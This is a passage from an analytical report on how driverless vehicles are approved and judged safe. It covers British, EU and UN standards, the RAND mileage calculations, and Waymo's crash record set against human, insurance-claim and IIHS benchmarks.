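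These are good arguments against making a collision rate a condition of authorisation. They are weaker against setting a target for the annual review, because large fleets will eventually produce the missing data. A published target would also make it harder for a minister to call a disappointing record good enough.

### Why it rejected a higher standard

The department also considered a standard higher than careful and competent driving. It objected that nobody had defined such a standard, that it would go beyond the UN regulation, and that the extra requirements would delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. It added that careful and competent driving is already better than average driving.

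When the previous government proposed "competent and careful" as the standard, 56 per cent of respondents to its consultation agreed and 39 per cent disagreed. Some critics doubted that the vehicles could meet even this standard, so those who disagreed did not necessarily all want a stricter one. The respondents were also not a representative sample of the public. In later workshops, people supported the standard moderately, and more readily once they understood that it was higher than average driving, but they often found the phrase ambiguous.

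The complaint that a higher standard has no definition is weak, because the department admits that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. A higher standard can also be precise. The EU's cut-in rule is based on an ADS taking a tenth of a second to begin braking, which is faster than any human. A regulator could also take a reference driver like Waymo's and require the software to do as well as a version that responds a fifth faster. The argument about delay is more persuasive, but only if the vehicles that a higher standard would delay are safer than the people they would replace.

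### Testing a careful driver

To make its standard usable, the department expressed it as behaviour that an examiner can observe. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework used to assess driving examiners. The new framework defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping.

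This lets an examiner check whether a vehicle slows down near a school without waiting for collision data. The department also expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles as a group will be as safe as such drivers.

That inference works better for people than for software. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because people who can handle roundabouts and parked cars can usually also recognise a long bus. A robotaxi may drive well for weeks and then treat the back half of an articulated bus as empty space. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, an examiner watching for 100 hours has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Observed driving can therefore reveal bad habits, but the safety case has to cover rare failures.

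### One phrase, several meanings

Nolte and colleagues' warning that people use "safe" in different senses applies to these legal standards too. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers as a whole injure someone once every million miles, and careful drivers once every three million. An ADS that injured someone once every two million miles would meet the EU definition, which compares it with human driving in general, but fail the UN and British standards.

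Countries may apply the same wording differently. In May 2026, Britain proposed that the UN guidance include a request for manufacturers to explain how they had applied the "competent and careful" standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal would allow both comparisons with a reference driver and assessments of behaviour.

These approaches can give different results for the same vehicle. Waymo's reference driver starts each emergency at whatever speed the software had chosen, so software that drives too fast past parked vans could still match the reference driver's performance. An examiner in the passenger seat would notice the speed, but might miss slow braking if no emergency came up during the test. Comparison with a reference driver would reveal the slow braking. A manufacturer that can choose between the two methods has an incentive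 to pick the one its vehicle passes. Authorities could prevent this by requiring both.

### Who sets the standard, and who checks it?

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, had several objections to the draft EU regulation, the most fundamental being that it let manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. ETSC argued that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet it. It also wanted that level to be higher than what human drivers already achieve, to help the EU halve road deaths and serious injuries by 2030.

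The Commission accepted some of the group's more specific suggestions, as a comparison with the final text shows.

| ETSC's objection to the draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria | Unchanged |
| Test speeds of 5 km/h for pedestrians and 15 km/h for cyclists are too low | Unchanged |
| No test of a right turn across a cyclist's path | Added |
| No test of following a bicycle | Added |
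| No independent access to the raw data from vehicles in use | Authorities can request data, but outside groups have no such right |

The objection to the speeds is strong. Five km/h is an ordinary walking pace, and a child running after a ball moves much faster. Electric bicycles in Europe can assist a rider up to 25 km/h. An authority can add harder tests, but a low written minimum gives manufacturers grounds to complain when one authority asks for more than another.

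ETSC's demand for independent data access came from the diesel emissions scandal. Volkswagen had sold cars with European type approval whose software detected an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Even without intending to cheat, engineers who know which tests a driverless vehicle will face may improve its performance in those tests more than its driving on the road. Authorities can reduce this risk by varying the tests, but they would need data from ordinary traffic to know whether that had worked.

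The quality of an approval also depends on the assessors' competence. The EU regulation requires them to be competent in ISO 26262 and the forerunner of ISO 21448, and to understand how safety relates to cybersecurity. It does not specifically require expertise in machine learning. The 2026 amendment did not add a reference to ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI components, although ISO had already published it. An assessor could therefore meet the written requirements without knowing how retraining a network might invalidate earlier test results.

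Mutual recognition makes the competence of the approving authority more important. During the drafting of the UN regulation, Switzerland asked whether the provisions on authorities' competence would also apply to an authority that receives an approval from abroad. Britain's delegate replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants it, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Mutual recognition avoids repeating the same assessment in dozens of countries. But it means that a manufacturer could apply to the least experienced authority, whose mistake would affect every country that recognised the approval.

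### The cost of waiting

The UN global text took about ten years to finalise. Since 2022, the EU's small-series cap has limited how many robotaxis of one type a company could register in a year. Waymo's school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles, more than twice that limit. If driverless cars are already much safer than human drivers, people have been injured in crashes that faster approval would have prevented. But approval is only one possible cause of the small European fleets. Companies may also have preferred to expand in American cities where they already had maps, depots and customers.

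The cap also has a benefit, because it limits how many vehicles can share a dangerous fault, much as a staged release does. But it stays the same however well the vehicles perform, so a manufacturer with three years of excellent data faces the same limit as one that has just started. A limit that rose as evidence accumulated would reward a good record and still restrict how widely an unproven system is deployed.

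The final EU regulation also lets member states keep regulating where driverless vehicles operate and how local transport services use them. During the drafting, DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology industry association, warned that certification authorities might not know whether to apply national requirements, EU requirements or both. A city might have good reasons to restrict robotaxis near its schools, but a company that must negotiate with each country gains less from a single European approval.

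### Is there evidence that approval works?

There is not yet good evidence that prior approval produces safer fleets. Regulation No. 185 is not in force, Britain has no large fleets, and the EU's have been limited in size. The British government's main evidence that self-driving vehicles can outperform average drivers comes from Waymo in the United States, where no federal authority approved the driving software in advance. That evidence supports at least Waymo's version of the technology, but it cannot show what an approval process adds.

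California's permits are the closest thing to evidence on whether approval before deployment works, and they did not reveal the faults in Uber's and Cruise's software. The EU and UN rules add audits and physical tests, so they might have done better, but the California cases don't show how much better.

Approval authorities could help show whether approval before deployment improves safety by publishing how many dangerous faults they found, and made manufacturers correct, before the vehicles entered service. This would be more direct evidence than a comparison of crash rates in Europe and America, where the roads, weather, speeds and companies differ. If an authority found no dangerous faults in its first 20 applications, either the manufacturers had done excellent work or the authority had not looked hard enough. A researcher could tell which by checking whether faults present at approval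 were later discovered on the road.

Manufacturers' annual reports to EU authorities could supply part of this evidence. The regulation requires the authorities to share them with each other and the Commission, but not with the public. Britain's annual assessment will be public, and its value will depend on whether it includes the distance driven, violations as well as crashes, and faults that authorisation missed.

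## What can be known before deployment: the RAND calculations and Waymo's crash record

Britain's Department for Transport refused to set a numerical safety target partly because a company would have to drive a huge distance to prove that it met one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no worse than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

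### How many miles would it take?

The simplest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. By the 3/*p* rule from the school bus example, it would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That distance is the minimum, because a single death would lengthen the test. Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have only a 55 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

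Showing that the cars are slightly better than human drivers takes far longer, because the two death rates are so close together. Let *H* be the human death rate per mile and *A* the improvement, so that *A* is 0.2 for a car that is 20 per cent safer. Kalra and Paddock's formula can then be written as

*n* = 6.2 × (1 − *A*) / (*A*² × *H*),

where *n* is the number of miles. The 6.2 comes from two demands on the test. It should have at most a 5 per cent chance of calling the cars safer when they are not, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Because *A* is squared, halving the improvement more than quadruples the distance.

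| Improvement on human drivers | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.1 billion |
| 20 per cent | 11 billion |
| 10 per cent | 51 billion |
| 5 per cent | 215 billion |

A hundred cars would need nearly 10,000 years to cover the last distance. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so an improvement in either can be shown sooner. Showing a 20 per cent improvement takes about 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

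Even these figures are optimistic, since they treat the human rate as known and fixed. Many crashes go unreported, and the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and regulations that would change as evidence came in.

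The calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list by a researcher who reworked the problem, objects that nobody would build such a car without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety beforehand. It is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that their car is ten times as safe as human drivers, and a 10 per cent chance that it is twice as dangerous. After 50 million miles without a death, their confidence that it is the safer car should rise from 90 to 96 per cent. If they had started at 50 per cent, the same miles would raise it only to 74.

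This better describes how a developer reasons, and it gives hazard analysis and simulation a definite role. But an outsider who doesn't share the engineers' initial confidence has no reason to accept their conclusion. Even according to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Deploying cars that are slightly better

A government has to decide how safe self-driving cars must be before it allows them, even if nobody can prove much about their safety in advance. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared a policy of allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

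Nobody knew how fast people would adopt self-driving cars or how fast the cars would improve, so RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* models 500 scenarios with different assumptions about introduction, adoption and improvement. In the model, cars can improve faster once they are on the road.

The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios over 15 years and in all of them over 30, as Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports. It saved thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. In the most extreme cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

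The two RAND studies are hard to apply together. A government that wanted to allow self-driving cars as soon as they were 10 per cent safer would need 51 billion miles of driving to confirm that they were. In practice it would have to act on a prediction that could be wrong.

A small invented model shows which assumptions matter. Human drivers kill 35,000 people a year. Once self-driving cars go on sale, their share of driving grows by 2 percentage points a year. They are 10 per cent safer than human drivers in the first year and improve by 13 points a year until they are 75 per cent safer in the sixth, *whether or not anyone has deployed them*. The lives saved each year equal 35,000 × the cars' share of driving × their safety improvement over human drivers. The table compares the total lives saved over 15 years if the cars launch now with the total if they launch in the sixth year.

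| Assumption | Launch now | Wait | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 59,800 | 28,900 | Launch now, by 30,900 |
| Cars are really 50 per cent more dangerous than human drivers for the first three years | 56,600 | 28,900 | Launch now, by 27,700 |
| Buyers who waited catch up at once in the sixth year | 59,800 | 55,100 | Launch now, by 4,700 |
| After the third year, a bad crash keeps the cars off the road until the eleventh, when adoption starts again from zero | 9,000 | 28,900 | Wait, by 19,900 |

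The first row is calculated without assuming that deployment speeds up learning, and launching early still saves far more lives. Faster learning would increase the difference. Overestimating how safe the early cars are makes little difference to the total, because there are so few of them. However, about 2,100 more people would die in the first three years, including some who never chose to ride in one.

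Most of the benefit of launching early comes from the head start in adoption. This weakens the case for an early launch, because people may well buy a car that is 75 per cent safer more eagerly than one that is 10 per cent safer.

A backlash would reverse this result. If waiting carries no risk of a backlash, launching early is the better policy as long as the chance of one is below about 61 per cent. That threshold drops to 9 per cent if buyers who waited would catch up at once. Cruise's withdrawal shows that one crash can help to end a company's service, but Waymo kept expanding afterwards, so a backlash against one company need not stop the others.

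Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, also object on ethical grounds that early deployment may expose people on the road today to extra danger for the sake of future benefits that may never arrive. They cite a survey-based study in which people would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. If people react to real cars in the same way, deploying cars only 10 per cent safer than human drivers risks the backlash that would undo the gain.

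### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for evidence to replace some of these assumptions. The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by the company's researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver and sorts crashes into 11 types.

To compare Waymo fairly with human drivers, the researchers needed a human crash rate for similar driving. They took police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on roads other than motorways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Finally, they raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported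 to the police.

They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. The second figure is the right one to compare with a robotaxi company's rate, even though it can look inflated, because the company counts every crash that involves one of its cars.

The largest reduction in the 2025 study was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, driven through June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported these figures in September, and they were still Waymo's newest in early December.

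| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82 per cent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82 per cent |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95 per cent |

The next table breaks down the injury crashes. The last column gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated as if the human figure were exact, so the true uncertainty is greater.

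| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90 to over 99% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69 to 91% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |
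| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37 to 73% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |

Front-to-rear collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts don't show whether the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead or was hit from behind, but it was probably hit from behind in most of them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators, reports only one front-to-rear collision in which the Waymo car was behind, and that was in a simulation.

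### How far could the benchmark be wrong?

Correcting for unreported crashes raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by almost half, which makes the comparison more favourable to Waymo. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag and serious injury figures do not include this correction.

Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people inside to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

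The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so it is more useful for the EU's question than for Britain's. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because, as Waymo explains, nobody records how many miles they drive. If careful drivers had a third as many injury crashes as the average driver, their rate would be about 1.26 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 47 per cent lower.

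The method also does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. None of Waymo's cities in the comparison has much snow. These problems could shift the estimates by several points, but they seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

### Insurance claims and independent checks

Insurance claims provide a check on Waymo's crash record that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared third-party liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same postcodes. Its first study covered 3.8 million miles, and its second covered 25.3 million. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the second study.

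| Compared with | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Recent models, from 2018 to 2021 | 86 per cent | 90 per cent |

The second row shows that Waymo's advantage barely shrinks against newer cars, so modern equipment explains little of it. This matters because Koopman and Widen warn of a "risk subsidy", in which a new car looks safe because of its automatic emergency braking even though the computer driver makes it less safe. They cite an analysis of driver assistance that estimated 11 per cent more crashes with an automated feature on than with it off.

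Liability claims mostly concern crashes for which someone holds Waymo responsible, so they can miss driving that leads other people to hit its cars. Waymo's own comparison counts every crash regardless of fault, and the two methods make up for some of each other's weaknesses.

Both depend on Waymo's cooperation. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

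Like Waymo, the IIHS found that Waymo's vehicles had lower crash rates, but its results for individual cities differ from Waymo's. It found rates 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90 per cent. The IIHS seems to have counted many minor crashes that Waymo's injury figures leave out, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of benchmark may explain more, because the injury crash rate Waymo uses for human drivers in San Francisco is more than three times the rate it uses for Phoenix.

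Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as another exception to the overall result. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical of the whole comparison and points out that crash data for automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Researchers can at least attempt the comparison because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted.

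Nothing comparable exists for the other fleets. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, but it has no mileage data, so it compares only the mix of crashes. The mix can support a claim about crash rates but can't prove it. By Waymo's figures, for example, junction collisions make up 39 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes and 8 per cent of Waymo's, but a fleet that crashed twice as often as human drivers could have the same mix as Waymo.

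The best evidence that Waymo's results do not carry over to other companies comes from Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than that of human ride-hailing drivers, while Cruise's was significantly higher. The samples were small, about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but the two companies had very different results in the same city under the same permit system. A regulator should therefore not treat Waymo's record as evidence that cars from Tesla or any other company are safe.

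### Is there enough mileage to say anything about deaths?

Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it includes them in the category of serious injury or worse.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost equal Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million. Koopman and Widen use a more recent American rate of one death per 74 million miles, which would lower the minimum to about 222 million. At roughly 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have passed 350 million by early December.

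However, the minimum applies only if nobody has died. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, and its summary does not list deaths separately. If one crash was fatal, the distance needed rises to about 350 million miles at the more recent rate, or 435 million at the 2013 rate.

The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark, because it includes motorways and country roads. If the rate on the city streets where Waymo operates were half as high, the company would need twice as many miles to show that its cars reduce deaths. Waymo's record is compatible with a large reduction in deaths and gives no sign of an increase, but it does not yet prove a reduction.

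Waymo's vehicles were in three crashes that caused serious injuries, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is between about 85 and 99 per cent.

Waymo's totals to December 2025 also imply three serious crashes, so the company drove about 100 million more miles without another one, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. This may be a real improvement, but some recent crashes may be missing, because Waymo counts a serious crash only after it has the police report and marks the case as "unknown" until then.

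### What an average cannot show

Koopman and Widen accept that an automated vehicle should be at least as safe overall as a human driver in comparable conditions. They deny that this is enough, and add five criteria:

- it should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups;
- it should almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person;
- its maker should follow the industry's safety standards;
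- no single behaviour or feature should pose an unreasonable risk;
- its maker should deal with questions of fairness, openness and accountability.

An extreme case illustrates their reasons. If automated vehicles halved road deaths, but every remaining victim was a child getting on or off a school bus, hardly anyone would accept the result despite the excellent average.

Waymo's figures are reassuring for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as broad groups, because injury crashes with all three have fallen sharply. The figures don't measure the risk to smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, road workers or children. Records of human drivers' crashes seldom include the mileage or exposure needed to calculate a rate for these groups, so more driving by Waymo will not solve the problem by itself.

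Forty years of perfect driving does not excuse a driver in court if she negligently runs a red light and kills someone, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a computer more leniently. Waymo's injury rate does not include the times its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, because they hit no one.

The objection is sound, although it can go too far. If regulators took a fleet off the road for every avoidable mistake, its passengers would go back to human drivers, who injure more people. When a fleet's average safety record is good, it is sensible to keep the service running while the company corrects a fault, or to restrict the service where the fault matters, but not to leave the fault uncorrected.

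Counting only the crashes a vehicle causes can also make it look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that are never at fault but are hit from behind twice as often as human-driven cars. A company that counted only the crashes it caused would report a perfect record. They therefore want two comparisons, one of the crashes the vehicle caused and one of all its crashes. Waymo publishes only the second, which shows a reduction in front-to-rear injuries, so its cars do not fit the imagined case.

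An average over several years also mixes many versions of the software. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, then at 4 million miles a week Waymo would have about five such crashes in the first week instead of three. Its overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, which is too small a change to notice. Waymo correctly says that splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes in each group, and it relies on its release process to judge each version.

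Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 80 per cent after 7.1 million miles and 82 per cent after 271.3 million, even though the company spent years changing its software and entered several new cities. This is somewhat reassuring, because the figure would probably have been less steady if Waymo had often released much worse software.

A developer needs separate evidence of safety for each new city. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious injury crashes in Atlanta, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Over that distance, human drivers would have been in about two such crashes, with a 15 per cent chance of being in none. The 87 per cent reduction in crashes causing any injury is much better evidence because those crashes are more common.

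The hardest problem is a failure that affects many cars at once. Confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently, as they mostly do among human drivers, but a bad update or a power cut that switches off traffic lights could endanger hundreds of robotaxis in the same hour. Waymo estimates that, over its whole history, it has been in 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have been. An update that disabled the brakes on a fleet of more than 3,000 cars could cause enough crashes in one morning to offset that reduction, and the record of the previous 271 million miles would not have shown the risk.

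### Leading measures

Deaths and injuries are lagging measures, because they reveal a danger only after it has hurt someone. Leading measures, such as near misses, hard braking and traffic violations, can reveal it sooner.

Improvements in frequent events such as hard braking can be detected far sooner than improvements in deaths. If a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, then by Kalra and Paddock's formula engineers could detect a 20 per cent improvement in about 124,000 miles. A hundred cars driving 200 miles a day would cover that in just over six days, but they would need more than 1,500 years to detect the same improvement in deaths. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* used the same reasoning in 2020. Its 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, which Waymo tracked to follow its longer-term progress.

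But a leading measure is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm it is supposed to predict. Hard braking is a poor measure by itself, because a car that brakes hard for a child has done the right thing. Developers can also reduce hard braking without improving safety, for instance by making the car brake more gently and pass closer to pedestrians. Koopman and Widen add that nobody can fully confirm a prediction about deaths until the cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles.

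Minor events also have to share causes with serious ones to predict them. Near misses at junctions probably predict collisions there, but no number of them would have revealed that a Cruise car would pull over with a pedestrian underneath it, because that fault appeared only after an impact.

Traffic violations avoid part of this difficulty, because passing a stopped school bus is wrong whether or not it predicts an injury. Such violations are also common enough to measure if the rate is calculated per stopped bus rather than per mile.

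Waymo could test its leading measures with data it already has. It could record the rate of near misses for each release and each city, use it to predict the injury rate, and publish the predicted and actual injury rates once the injuries were known. If releases with more near misses also had higher injury rates, regulators would have grounds to act on near misses alone. Otherwise, Waymo would know that near misses were the wrong events to track.
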